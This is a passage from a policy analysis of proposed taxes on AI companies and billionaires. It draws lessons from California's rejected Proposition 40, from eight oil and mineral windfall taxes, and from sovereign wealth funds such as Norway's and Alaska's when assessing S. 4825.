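Building a Better California, the main group opposing the tax, raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin (ABC News, *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects*, 2026). Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was another large donor. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one.

The opponents raised about a third of a cent for each dollar the tax was meant to collect. The donations also made sense for individuals, since someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, and a $100 million donation would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the tax by one percentage point. Few supporters had a comparable stake. The $100 billion the tax was meant to collect would have been worth about $2,500 to each of the state's 39 million residents, but most of it would have reached them indirectly,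 through hospitals and clinics.

Opponents spent much of their money trying to pass new laws. Billionaires put Propositions 41 and 42 on the ballot partly as insurance, because either could have cancelled the tax by winning more votes than Proposition 40 (Daily Bruin, *Californians reject Prop 40, preventing one-time billionaire tax*, 2026). Proposition 41 failed. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) found that billionaires supplied most of the funding for Proposition 42, some $159 million. The measure's advertisements were mostly about protecting pensions and retirement accounts, much as Australia's miners had talked about retirement savings.

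This leaves the tax's supporters worse off than if they had never tried. Only another ballot measure can undo Proposition 42. The proposition covers business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets, so it would probably block a state version of S. 4825 or a state tax on the value of an AI model. A charge on tokens or sales may still be possible because it is a different kind of tax. Proposition 42 does not bind Congress.

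#### The billionaires who left

Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with California in anticipation of the proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. Brin's donations came from an address in Reno, Nevada. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and arranged for Meta to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake, according to the Associated Press' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

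The measure applied to anyone who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so that leaving later would not avoid the tax. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to that date. Even if the date had held, billionaires who left would have stopped paying California's income tax, which relies heavily on the richest residents. Opponents called this a "permanent hole in the state budget" (Backus 2026, *California Prop 40 results*). At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent loss of $5 billion a year would cancel out a one-time gain of $100 billion. Whether departures would have cost that much is unknown, but the argument let opponents present themselves as defenders of public services.

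A federal tax is much less vulnerable here. Moving to Nevada doesn't escape it, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

#### Why it lost

Money was clearly part of the explanation, but the same voters went against rich donors' wishes by extending a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Elsewhere, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists billionaires in Texas and other states whose candidates, or whose own campaigns, lost on the same day.

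Unlike the taxes that passed, Proposition 40 taxed assets instead of income, and its opponents included people whom Democratic voters trust. Governor Gavin Newsom campaigned against it, and so did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which worried about how the state would divide the money. Campaign spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was also far smaller, so the three elections don't show how much of the difference in results came from spending and how much from the design of the tax. Advertising against a tax probably works best when it can quote people who would normally support the tax.

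In June, just before the measure qualified for the ballot, the union sponsoring it offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but Newsom's office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed and the talks failed. After that, nobody could amend the text, and the measure could only pass or fail as written. Norway's government, by contrast, cut its rate after the consultation and again to win votes in parliament, and its tax passed. The union says it may try again in 2028.

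### What polls show

The polling from the midterms is only indirect evidence about support for an AI tax. In one survey, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people named corruption or the cost of living. The survey shows concern about AI, but a concerned voter could want a tax, a ban or stricter safety rules.

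Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Voting against a local data centre has little downside for the voter, and it prevents noise, water use and higher electricity bills nearby. The benefit of a windfall tax is less certain, and opponents can argue that it would reduce the voter's own pension.

The Associated Press' voter poll found that most Californians under 30 voted for Proposition 40, while roughly seven in ten of those aged 65 and over voted against it. About half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it, compared with around four in ten of those with higher incomes. Older people are more likely to vote and to own shares, so the retirement-savings argument is effective even against a tax that only billionaires would pay.

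Early support for an AI tax should therefore count for less than support that remains after a campaign against it. Polls on Australia's tax were nearly evenly split at first, and support fell by only a few points, but that was enough to frighten a party with an election approaching. Sponsors would learn more by polling people after presenting the opponents' arguments, including the claims about pensions and jobs.

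## Why some resource taxes were repealed and others lasted

The three biggest companies that would pay Australia's Minerals Resource Rent Tax agreed to it, but Parliament repealed it after two years. Queensland raised its coal royalties in 2022 without the industry's agreement, and the new rates have outlasted both an expensive campaign against them and the government that introduced them. So a tax can last without a deal with the industry, and a deal doesn't guarantee that it will.

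The table compares eight special taxes on oil, gas and minerals. Governments repealed or cut the first five, and the other three are still in force.

| Tax | Top rate | In force | Promised and collected | Main reason it ended or lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, Minerals Resource Rent Tax | 22.5% of profit above a set return | 2012–2014 | A$3bn forecast for the first year, under A$200m expected by its end | Almost no revenue, and an opposition that had promised repeal |
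| United States, Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax | 70% of the price above a base | 1980–1988 | $393bn promised, $80bn collected | The oil price fell below the base |
| Alaska, 2007 oil tax | 75% of profit | 2007–2013 | About $6bn in fiscal year 2012 | The state wanted more drilling |
| Zambia, copper windfall tax | 75% | 2008–2009 | $415m forecast for 2008, but the price stayed high enough for only about six months | The copper price collapsed |
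| Mongolia, copper and gold windfall tax | 68% of the price above a base | 2006–2010 | A major source of budget revenue in the boom | The government wanted a new mine |
| Norway, petroleum tax | 78% of profit, including company tax | Since 1975, at 78% since 1992 | About NOK 1.3tn of state petroleum income in 2022 | Shared costs and agreement between parties |
| Australia, Petroleum Resource Rent Tax | 40% of profit above a set return | Since 1988 | A$28bn in the first 25 years, A$7bn in a recent five | It cost gas exporters little |
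| Queensland, 2022 coal royalties | 40% of the price above A$300 a tonne | Since 2022 | A$1.2bn promised over four years, A$5.8bn collected in the first | High early revenue, and both main parties kept them |

### Taxes that stopped collecting

The Minerals Resource Rent Tax was the weaker tax that Julia Gillard negotiated with the big miners after the 2010 campaign. Its nominal rate was 30%, but an allowance for the miners' skill exempted a quarter of the profit, cutting the effective rate to 22.5%. Two other deductions removed most of the remaining taxable profit.

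The starting-value deduction was meant to protect companies that had invested before the tax existed. They could deduct the value of an existing mine over its remaining life, up to 25 years, and could use the mine's market value instead of what they had spent on it. Market value is roughly what buyers expect a mine to earn, allowing for delay and risk, so deducting it exempted most of the expected profit. The Conversation's *Mining tax design is responsible for revenue shortfall* explains that established miners would pay much only if prices rose well above the market's expectations.

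The other deduction was the credit for state royalties that Fortescue challenged in court. Suppose a mine is worth A$20 billion when the tax begins and earns A$2 billion a year before royalties:

- At 22.5%, the tax on that profit is A$450 million.
- The mine has paid its state A$300 million in royalties, which leaves A$150 million.
- One twenty-fifth of its starting value is A$800 million. Deducting that saves A$180 million of tax, so the company owes nothing.

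If higher prices raised the profit to A$3 billion and the royalty to A$400 million, the company would owe A$95 million, or about 3% of its profit.

The credit also gave the states a reason to raise their royalties, because a company that owed the federal tax would get the money back from the federal government. The states did raise them, and Queensland's increase took effect in October 2012, three months after the federal tax began. The federal government had threatened to stop crediting royalties but backed down.

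The Treasury had little warning of the shortfall. Its head, Martin Parkinson, told senators that officials could track prices, export volumes, the exchange rate and royalties, but could not see which starting values the companies had picked or how much of the price at the port they would attribute to the mine. The tax did not cover the companies' profits from railways and ports.

Prices also fell. *Dissenting Report by Senator Bishop*, which defended the tax on behalf of the governing Labor Party, blamed low revenue on a sharp drop in iron ore and coal prices in the tax's first quarter, along with a strong Australian dollar. Even the miners' own lobby group agreed that the tax was behaving as a rent tax should. This defence is only partly right. A rent tax should collect little in a bad year, but an expert witness told the same inquiry that the starting values would cut revenue substantially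 for at least five years.

The opposition had promised at two elections to repeal the tax, and it won the second, in 2013. Its first repeal bill failed. The second passed in September 2014, after a deal with a small party led by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman. In return, the government delayed the end of several benefits that Labor had meant the tax to fund, including a payment to parents of schoolchildren, which continued for another two years.

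A rent tax on AI companies could have the same flaw. If Anthropic could deduct its market value over 25 years, last spring's valuation of $965 billion would exempt the first $38.6 billion of its profit each year. Full credit for state taxes on data centres would encourage states to raise those taxes.

The US windfall tax failed more slowly. From 1971 the federal government held the price of much American oil below the world price, and in 1979 President Carter decided to end the controls. The price of some old oil would then rise from about $6 a barrel to about $24 at no extra cost to its producers, and Congress wanted part of the gain.

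The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes the tax as an excise on the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. Despite its name, the tax took no account of profit, except for a cap. Major companies paid 70% of the difference on most existing oil. In 1980 the base for that oil averaged $12.81 and the world price $32.37, so the tax on a barrel sold at the world price would have been about $13.70. By 1988 the base had risen to $19.54 and the price had fallen to $13.25, so there was nothing to tax.

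Congress expected the windfall tax on oil to raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their ordinary taxable income, which reduced other tax revenue, so the Congressional Research Service puts the net gain at $38 billion, about 17% of the net forecast. Estimates of how much the tax reduced domestic oil production range from 1.2% to 8%.

Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 to repeal the US windfall profit tax on crude oil, but it was not repealed until August 1988. The tax raised nearly $55 billion between 1981 and 1983, and Congress was reluctant to lose the money. In 1987 the tax raised $15 million, while companies and the tax authority still had to do the paperwork. The Senate then voted 58 to 40 for repeal, and the House passed the trade bill containing it by 312 to 107. The tax would have expired by October 1993 anyway.

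A tax on AI that applied only above a fixed price per token would probably follow the same course, because developers keep cutting their prices.

### Taxes that governments gave up for new investment

Alaska's 2007 oil tax was raising a lot of money when the state replaced it. Governor Sarah Palin, a Republican, had won its passage with votes from both parties. The tax took 25% of a company's net income per barrel. The rate rose by 0.4 percentage points for each dollar of that income above $30, and more slowly at very high prices. If a barrel was worth $105 at the well and cost $25 to produce, the net income was $80, the rate was 45% and the tax was $36.

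The companies argued that this left them too little reason to drill when prices were high. Output had fallen from about 2 million barrels a day in 1988 to little more than half a million, and most of the state's budget depended on oil. In 2013 Palin's Republican successor, Sean Parnell, signed a replacement with a flat 35% rate and a credit for each barrel. The new tax on the same barrel would be about $23.

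Opponents collected enough signatures to put the new law to a referendum in August 2014. The oil companies spent more than $14 million defending it, many times what its opponents had, and about 53% of voters chose to keep it. Oil prices then halved within months. At low prices the 2007 tax would also have raised little, so Alaska lost the most revenue from the change in the years when oil was expensive. In 2020 voters rejected another attempt to raise the tax, by a wider margin.

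Zambia's windfall tax on copper lasted a year. In April 2008 the government began charging 25% when copper passed $2.50 a pound, 50% above $3 and 75% above $3.50. It also cancelled agreements that had promised mining companies stable taxes for many years, and the companies threatened to sue. By October copper was below $2.50, and by December it was below $1.50 and mines were laying off thousands of workers. President Levy Mwanawasa had died in August. His successor, Rupiah Banda, came from the same party and removed the tax in the next budget.

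Disputes over mining tax in Zambia continued. In January 2015 the government raised the royalty on open-pit mines from 6% to 20%. The Canadian company Barrick said it would suspend its Lumwana mine, and within months the government had cut the rate to 9%.

Mongolia's parliament took only days to pass its windfall tax in May 2006. The tax took 68% of the price of copper above $2,600 a tonne and of gold above $500 an ounce. With copper at $7,000, that came to nearly $3,000 a tonne before allowances. Much of the revenue came from Erdenet, a copper mine in which the Mongolian state owned 51%, so the government was partly taxing itself. Gold is easy to carry across a border, and miners sold much less of it to the central bank.

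Ivanhoe Mines and Rio Tinto would not build the much larger Oyu Tolgoi copper mine under the tax. In August 2009 parliament voted to end it from January 2011, and in October the government signed an agreement for the mine. The state received 34% of the project but had to borrow its share of the cost from the other investors. The debt grew so large that dividends looked decades away, until the investors wrote off about $2.4 billion of it in 2022.

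In all three places, the government wanted companies to spend more, and the companies could wait. Jaakkola and colleagues describe this cycle, and a government that wants AI developers to build the next model is in the same position.

### Taxes that lasted

Norway has taxed oil profits at a combined 78% since 1992, when the ordinary company tax was 28% and the special petroleum tax was 50%. As later governments of both the left and the right cut the company tax to 22%, they raised the special tax to 56%, so oil companies gained nothing from the cuts.

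Companies accept the rate because the state also bears 78% of their costs. Since 2022 a company has been able to deduct its whole investment from the special tax in the year it spends the money. If it has no profit to deduct from, the state pays it the tax value of the loss in cash the following year. The state is therefore a silent partner, as under the cash-flow tax described earlier. On a field that costs NOK 1 billion to develop, the company ends up investing about NOK 220 million and keeps 22% of the surplus.

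Norway cut its special tax on oil companies in 1986. When the pandemic reduced oil demand in 2020, parliament instead kept the rate and let companies deduct new investment faster. Because the state shares the costs, it could encourage investment without lowering the rate. The state is also an investor, with direct shares in many fields and two-thirds of the oil company Equinor.

Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax, which is separate from the mining tax and much older, has survived but has never raised much from gas exports. It takes 40% of an offshore project's profit after the company has recovered its costs, and unused deductions for those costs grow each year by an uplift rate. For exploration spending, that rate was originally 15 percentage points above the government bond rate. With bonds at 5%, an unused A$1 billion deduction would grow to A$6.2 billion in ten years. Projects to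 export liquefied gas (LNG) take many years and tens of billions of dollars to build, so their deductions grew faster than their income. AAP's *Gas exporters face grilling amid 25 per cent levy push* summarises critics' argument that these deductions are too generous for modern gas projects.

Governments have adjusted it twice in recent years. A 2019 law reduced the uplift rates, and from July 2023 LNG projects could use deductions against only 90% of their income, so that they would pay something each year.

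The debate reopened in 2026, when a war in the Middle East raised energy prices. In March the Senate set up an inquiry, and the Treasury was studying a windfall levy on gas and thermal coal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia to Consider Natural Gas Export Tax as Profits Spike* (2026). The Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a flat 25% levy on gas exports, told the inquiry that the levy would raise A$17 billion a year. Macquarie University's *Push for 25% gas export tax intensifies* reports that the petroleum tax had raised A$7 billion in five years. The A$17 billion is best read as an upper estimate, because a levy on revenue, like any royalty, can make a marginal project unprofitable.

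According to SBS, Ken Henry, the former Treasury head whose review led to the 2010 mining tax, told the inquiry that the petroleum tax does so little that nobody should use it as an argument against reform. Higher taxes on gas exporters had unusual supporters, including a Liberal spokesman, a Labor backbencher and the chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank. But the Australian Greens' *Inquiry calls for gas tax review after Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that the committee reached no majority position on changing the tax in its final report in May.

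The petroleum tax is still in force, but gas exporters hardly pay it. That is probably part of why it has lasted, since they have had little reason to spend money on getting it repealed. The tax has also made reform harder, because its defenders can say that a rent tax already exists.

Queensland's coal royalties are the best recent example of a government keeping a charge that companies strongly dislike. Until July 2022, the highest rate was 15%, charged on the part of the price above A$150 a tonne. The state then added rates of 20% on the part between A$175 and A$225, 30% on the part between A$225 and A$300, and 40% above that. The royalty on a tonne sold for A$350 rose from A$43.25 to A$69.50, while the royalty on a tonne sold for A$150 did not change.

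Queensland Treasury's *Budget Strategy and Outlook 2022–23* forecast that the new rates would raise about A$1.2 billion over four years, because Treasury assumed that coal prices would soon fall. Prices stayed high, and the new rates raised A$5.8 billion in the first year, with another A$3.6 billion expected in the second, according to *Budget Strategy and Outlook 2024–25*. Because Queensland's government had promised so little revenue, the new rates looked successful within months, whereas Australia's federal government had promised billions from its mining tax and collected almost nothing.

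No member of the Queensland Parliament voted against the new coal royalty rates (Tancredi, 2022, *New progressive coal royalties passed unopposed in QLD parliament*). The industry launched its campaign later, in November 2022, at a reported cost of up to A$40 million, and the premier demanded that the head of the mining lobby go (InDaily Queensland, 2022, *Coal wars ramp up*). The government spent at least A$3 million on its own advertising, according to figures given to parliament.

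With an election approaching, Queensland's Labor government passed the *Progressive Coal Royalties Protection (Keep Them in the Bank) Act 2024*, which stops ministers from lowering the rates by regulation. A later parliament can still repeal the Act, and *Queensland's coal royalty pantomime*, a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the protection as notional. The Act's main effect is that a government that wants to cut the rates has to put the cut to a public vote in parliament.

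Labor lost the election that October. The new premier, David Crisafulli, had said before the vote that he would leave the royalties alone, and Mining Connection's *Queensland Premier Rules Out Changes to Coal Royalty Scheme* (2025) reported that he repeated this in August 2025. A month later, BHP and its partner Mitsubishi announced that they would mothball a mine and cut about 750 jobs, and partly blamed the royalties. The government still did not change them. Mining Weekly's *Queensland budget misses mark on resource sector reform* quotes the mining lobby complaining that the new government had adopted Labor's "bad policy". GRACosway (2026), a lobbying firm, noted in June 2026 that the government had confirmed the royalties again.

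The Queensland government could hardly afford to do otherwise. It expects a deficit of A$6.2 billion in 2026–27, and Queensland Treasury's *Budget Strategy and Outlook 2026-27* forecasts A$6.9 billion from all coal royalties that year. The state gains less than these figures suggest, because the federal government gives less sales tax revenue to states with more income of their own. Queensland's share was due to fall by A$2.3 billion in 2025–26, and Queensland Treasury's *Budget Strategy and Outlook 2025–26* attributes about half of the reduction in the state's assessed needs to coal.

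### Testing the explanations

The next table shows how well six common explanations of why taxes last fit the eight cases. "Price fell" means the price fell by a large amount while the tax was in force. A tax has named beneficiaries if the government linked its revenue to a payment for a particular group.

| Tax | Shares losses | Large revenue early | Named beneficiaries | Accepted by rival party | Taxing government owns the resource | Price fell |
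| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, mining | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes | No | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Alaska | Yes | Yes | No | Only at first | Yes | Yes |
| Zambia | No | Briefly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mongolia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Norway** | Yes | Slowly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Australia, petroleum** | Partly | Slowly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
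| **Queensland** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three taxes in bold are still in force.

A resource tax can last without the government sharing companies' losses, as Queensland's has, but sharing losses is probably essential at rates as high as Norway's. Five of the eight taxes had top rates above 60%, and of those only Norway's has lasted. The taxes have different bases, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because a company that bears all its losses and keeps only a quarter of its gains will stop investing.

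A government's promise to share losses also depends on its finances. Alaska gave companies credits for their spending and bought many of those credits for cash. After oil prices crashed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed $200 million of these payments in 2015 and $430 million in 2016, and the legislature ended the cash programme in 2017. An AI tax with refunds would carry the same risk, since developers would claim the most when investors had lost confidence in them.

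Early revenue delays repeal. It kept the American tax in place for most of Reagan's presidency, and the lack of it left the Australian mining tax without defenders. But Alaska gave up a tax that had recently raised billions of dollars, so revenue doesn't protect a tax against voters who fear that the industry will leave.

Spending a tax's revenue on a named group has protected the tax less than campaigners usually assume. Mongolia used windfall tax revenue for payments to families with children, but repealed the tax anyway and found other money for cash payments. Australian families also kept their payments for a while after the mining tax ended. People defend the payment they receive, and seldom care which tax pays for it. President Carter had suggested spending revenue from the American tax on mass transit, alternative energy and help with poor families' fuel costs, according to Tax Notes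 (2005), but the money went into the general budget. In Alaska, residents' dividend comes from a fund built on oil royalties, not on the production tax, so a voter could support a lower production tax without risking the dividend.

Queensland is the best evidence that resource taxes last when people benefit from them. In 2024 the government used its royalties to help give every household A$1,000 off its electricity bill. But the new government kept the royalties after the rebates had been paid, which suggests that its need for money mattered more than the benefit to households.

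In all three cases where the tax lasted, the main rival party accepted it. The two clearest partisan fights, over the Australian mining tax and the American windfall tax, ended in repeal. But a government can still change its own mind about a tax that other parties support. Zambia repealed its tax even though the main opposition party favoured higher mining taxes, and Mongolia's parliament voted for repeal while the two largest parties were governing together.

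Public ownership of the resource could also explain why some taxes lasted, but Alaska, Zambia and Mongolia owned their minerals and still repealed their taxes. Ownership makes it easier to defend a levy as the price of the resource. The American tax fell mostly on privately owned oil, so it is the closest of the eight to a tax on AI companies. Congress kept it for eight years and the Supreme Court upheld it, but its eventual repeal is not encouraging.

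Falling prices alone do not explain which taxes were repealed, because prices fell sharply at some point under all eight, including the three that lasted. Low prices did more damage to a separate tax than to one built into a regular payment. Queensland's top rates can go unused for years at almost no cost because they are part of a royalty that companies pay at any price. The American windfall tax had its own returns and rules, so once it collected nothing, the time companies still spent complying with it was an argument for repeal. This favours adding an AI levy to a tax that companies already file, such as the corporate income tax.

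Two conditions explain these cases better than any single one. For a tax to last, the rival party has to accept it, and the government has to be able to refuse to cut it when companies threaten to stop investing. Norway can refuse because it shares the cost of new fields. Queensland could refuse because it already had working mines and needed the money more than it needed new mines. Zambia and Mongolia could not refuse, and Alaska's voters decided that their state should not.

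### How much weight eight cases can bear

The statistical evidence for these explanations is weak. The rival party accepted five of the eight taxes, including all three that lasted. Five taxes picked at random from the eight would include all three about 18% of the time. Testing six explanations makes it more likely that at least one fits by chance. The explanation that combines two conditions has even weaker support, because it was devised after seeing the results.

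The cases are also not independent. Three are Australian, and Queensland's coal companies had been through the fight over the federal mining tax. Windfall taxes tend to begin near the top of a boom, when voters notice the profits, so prices are likely to fall soon afterwards however the tax is designed.

These eight are well known because something dramatic happened to them or because a government became rich. Including less famous taxes could change the conclusions. Britain introduced its Petroleum Revenue Tax in 1975, the same year as Norway's special tax. Both countries owned their oil and taxed production from the same sea, but Britain cut its rate to zero in 2016. Any explanation that relies on Norway has to account for what Britain did differently. One possibility is that British governments changed their oil taxes far more often.

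The verdict on Queensland is also provisional. Its new rates are only four years old, and the one change of government since then brought in a party that had promised to keep them. They must last six more years to meet the ten-year test, and coal companies can delay new mines throughout that time.

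## Keeping the money once it is collected

A government that collects a share of AI profits can still lose it by spending it all in a few good years or by investing it badly. The usual safeguard is a sovereign wealth fund. Several of these funds have protected their savings for decades, but regular payments to citizens have been much less secure. Alaska's fund, which AI proposals often cite, has grown to $91.9 billion, but the state legislature now decides how much to pay residents in the yearly dividend.

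### How a fund works

A sovereign wealth fund needs a rule for how much money goes in, a rule for what it can buy, a limit on how much comes out each year, and a body to run it.

The limit on withdrawals largely determines how long the money lasts. Suppose a fund of $100 billion earns 3% a year above inflation. If the government takes out 3% of its value at the start of each year, the fund is worth about $98 billion in today's prices after twenty years. If it takes out 5%, the fund is worth about $65 billion. The 5% rule pays out more in the first year ($5 billion against $3 billion), but after about 25 years its annual payout is smaller.

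| Fund | Money going in | What it owns | Money coming out | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | All the state's net oil and gas income | Foreign shares, bonds and property | About 3% a year over time | The central bank, for the finance ministry |
| Alaska | At least 25% of mineral royalties | Assets around the world | Up to 5% of average value a year | A state corporation |
| Alberta | 30% of resource income, later 15%, then nothing | At first many local loans and projects | For decades, most of its income | The cabinet, later a public investment manager |
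| Ireland (2024 fund) | 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 | A spread of financial assets | Nothing before 2041 | The state's debt agency |
| S. 4825 (proposed) | Half the shares of each large AI company | Those shares | Up to 5% a year, if Congress votes for it | Seven commissioners |

### Norway's withdrawals

Norway's government takes money from its fund each year to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue. Since 2001 the main parties have agreed that, over time, these withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% and lowered it to 3% in 2017. The guideline is not a law, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic in 2020, but then returned to roughly 3% or less.

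Prospect, a British magazine, values Norway's fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian. A 3% withdrawal is about $11,700 per person, which the state spends on public services rather than sending out cheques.

The fund invests only abroad, partly because spending oil money at home too quickly would push up wages, prices and the currency, which would hurt other exporters. Investing abroad also spreads the risk of an economy that relies on oil and prevents ministers from using the fund to prop up Norwegian companies. The fund may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

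Even this fund has political disputes, particularly over which companies to exclude on ethical grounds, as the Hoover Institution notes. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions pending a review of the rules, partly because ministers feared the fund would have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. The fund owns only a percent or two of each. If a stake that small can affect a country's ethics policy, an American fund that owned half of each company would face far more pressure.

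### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, the money originally saved. Starting in 1982, a formula in ordinary law set a yearly dividend for every resident.

The formula failed in 2016, after falling oil prices left the state with a large budget deficit. The legislature had approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected, according to *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the state supreme court's ruling on the veto.

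State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators argued that the law required the full payment. The court disagreed because Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from committing particular revenue to a particular purpose in advance, and the judges held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for the fund's income. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes their conclusion that the income is subject to "normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes".

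Since then legislators have bargained over the dividend each year, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702* (2024) describes. In 2026 the state House voted for $992.4 million, enough for about $1,500 a person, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division. The final budget provided $1,000 a person. A $200 energy payment brought the total to $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent that unexpectedly high oil prices funded the extra $200, and that after inflation, the $1,000 dividend in 2025 was the lowest since 1982.

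The dividend now competes with other state spending. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund supplies about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can freely allocate. The $674 million for the 2026 dividend is equal to less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion transfer.

Inflation also reduces the value of the principal unless the legislature adds to it. At the end of the last fiscal year, the state had made no such transfer for two years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Legislators can make up the difference later, but the constitution does not require them to.

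S. 4825, the Sanders bill, would give the public less protection than Alaskans had before 2016. Alaska's law required officials to pay a set amount. The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, so nobody would receive anything until Congress voted to spend the money. Congress could instead pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for Social Security benefits, which are paid without a yearly vote. A later Congress could still repeal that, but would have to do so openly. The shares themselves would have no constitutional protection.

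### Alberta and Ireland

Alberta created its Heritage Fund in 1976, the same year Alaska created its fund. The province at first deposited 30% of its income from oil, gas and other resources, then cut the share to 15% in 1983 and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices collapsed. By then the government had also begun moving the fund's investment income into its ordinary budget. The fund was worth about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and roughly C$30 billion in 2025, which is about the same after inflation.

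Alberta did not properly resume deposits when oil prices recovered. In 2006 it sent every resident a C$400 cheque instead. Norway made its first deposit in 1996, nine years after Alberta had stopped, and now has a fund many times larger. Norway could tax its oil more heavily than a province can, but Alberta's main problem was that its governments followed the deposit rule only while it was convenient.

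Few legal limits on withdrawals hold when a government is short of money. In 2001 Ireland set up a pension reserve fund that was not supposed to pay anything out until 2025, but between 2009 and 2011 ministers put about €20 billion of it into two failing banks. Although they had a strong case, because a banking collapse would have hurt future pensioners too, every fund eventually faces this kind of emergency.

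Ireland started again in 2024 with the Future Ireland Fund, which depends on company tax receipts that the state's budget watchdog considers unreliable. Its deposits are based on the size of the economy, not the amount of tax collected. If Apple or Microsoft moved its profits elsewhere, the government would have to cut other spending, borrow to make the deposits, or stop them as Alberta did. An AI fund that relied on yearly taxes from a few developers would be in the same position.

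Shares avoid part of this problem because a government receives them once. A later legislature cannot skip next year's deposit and would have to sell the shares instead.

### What an AI fund could pay

S. 4825, also a U.S. Senate bill, would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to its sponsors' summary. The table compares this with what smaller holdings would pay, assuming a yearly payout of 5% and a population of 340 million.

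| Holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 4825, at the sponsors' estimate | $7tn | $350bn | $1,030 |
| S. 4825, if the companies lose half their value | $3.5tn | $175bn | $515 |
| 5% of all the same companies | $700bn | $35bn | $103 |
| 5% of one company worth $1tn | $50bn | $2.5bn | $7 |

A donated stake in one company would therefore pay for very little, even if that company did extremely well. OpenAI would have to be worth about $140 trillion for a 5% stake to pay everyone $1,000 a year. Those payments would total $350 billion a year, only about 3% of American wages, which Prospect puts at almost $12 trillion in 2024.

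The payout would also be less steady than in Alaska, which bases its withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years. S. 4825 uses a one-year average. Suppose a fund worth $100 billion drops to $40 billion and stays there. Under S. 4825, the payout falls from $5 billion to $2 billion as soon as the average fully reflects the drop. With a five-year average, it falls to $4.4 billion in the first year and reaches $2 billion in the fifth. This gives families time to adjust, but the fund pays out 11% of its remaining value in the first year.

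### Finding the cash

The larger problem is getting cash from the shares. S. 4825 bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) estimates that a 5% payout is about ten times the typical dividend rate of technology companies. At a 0.5% dividend rate, the $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or $103 a person.

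The government's directors could push for higher dividends, but half of any dividend would go to private shareholders. To provide $350 billion a year for the public, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. At last spring's valuation, Anthropic's share would be about $48 billion a year, out of revenue of about $68 billion. That would leave it little for staff or computing, let alone training its next model.

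The alternative is to sell shares. The bill does not clearly stop the commissioners from doing this, but the bill would not replace the shares they sold. If the fund sold 5% of its holding each year and the companies issued no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. Cameron concludes that the government cannot keep both the influence that comes with shares and the money from selling them. However, a government could sell part of its stake and keep enough shares to have meaningful influence.

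Selling shares can also lower their price. Investors would have to find $350 billion a year to buy the fund's shares, on top of what the companies were raising themselves. If this pushed prices down by 2%, the fund's remaining $6.65 trillion would lose $133 billion, more than a third of what the sales had raised. Small, predictable sales would do less damage, because investors could plan for them. A government that needed cash in a crisis would probably have to sell quickly, when prices were already low.

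Prospect reports another objection, that a government with a budget deficit can only fund a sovereign wealth fund by borrowing. This is less true of shares in AI companies that the government gets for free. But each year it kept them, it would pay interest on debt it could have repaid by selling them, so keeping the shares is a bet that they will return more than the interest rate on government bonds.

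### Everything in one industry

Norway invested its income from one industry in small holdings in thousands of companies, while S. 4825 would leave the public with large holdings in the AI industry. Americans' finances already depend heavily on that industry. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A crash in AI stocks would reduce people's retirement savings, the government's capital gains tax receipts and the fund's payments at the same time.

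A good argument for keeping the AI shares anyway is that they would act as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be worth more, so the fund would pay most when people most needed help. A broader fund would be worse insurance because it would also own companies that AI had harmed. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI tools have already reduced revenue at some software companies in 2026.

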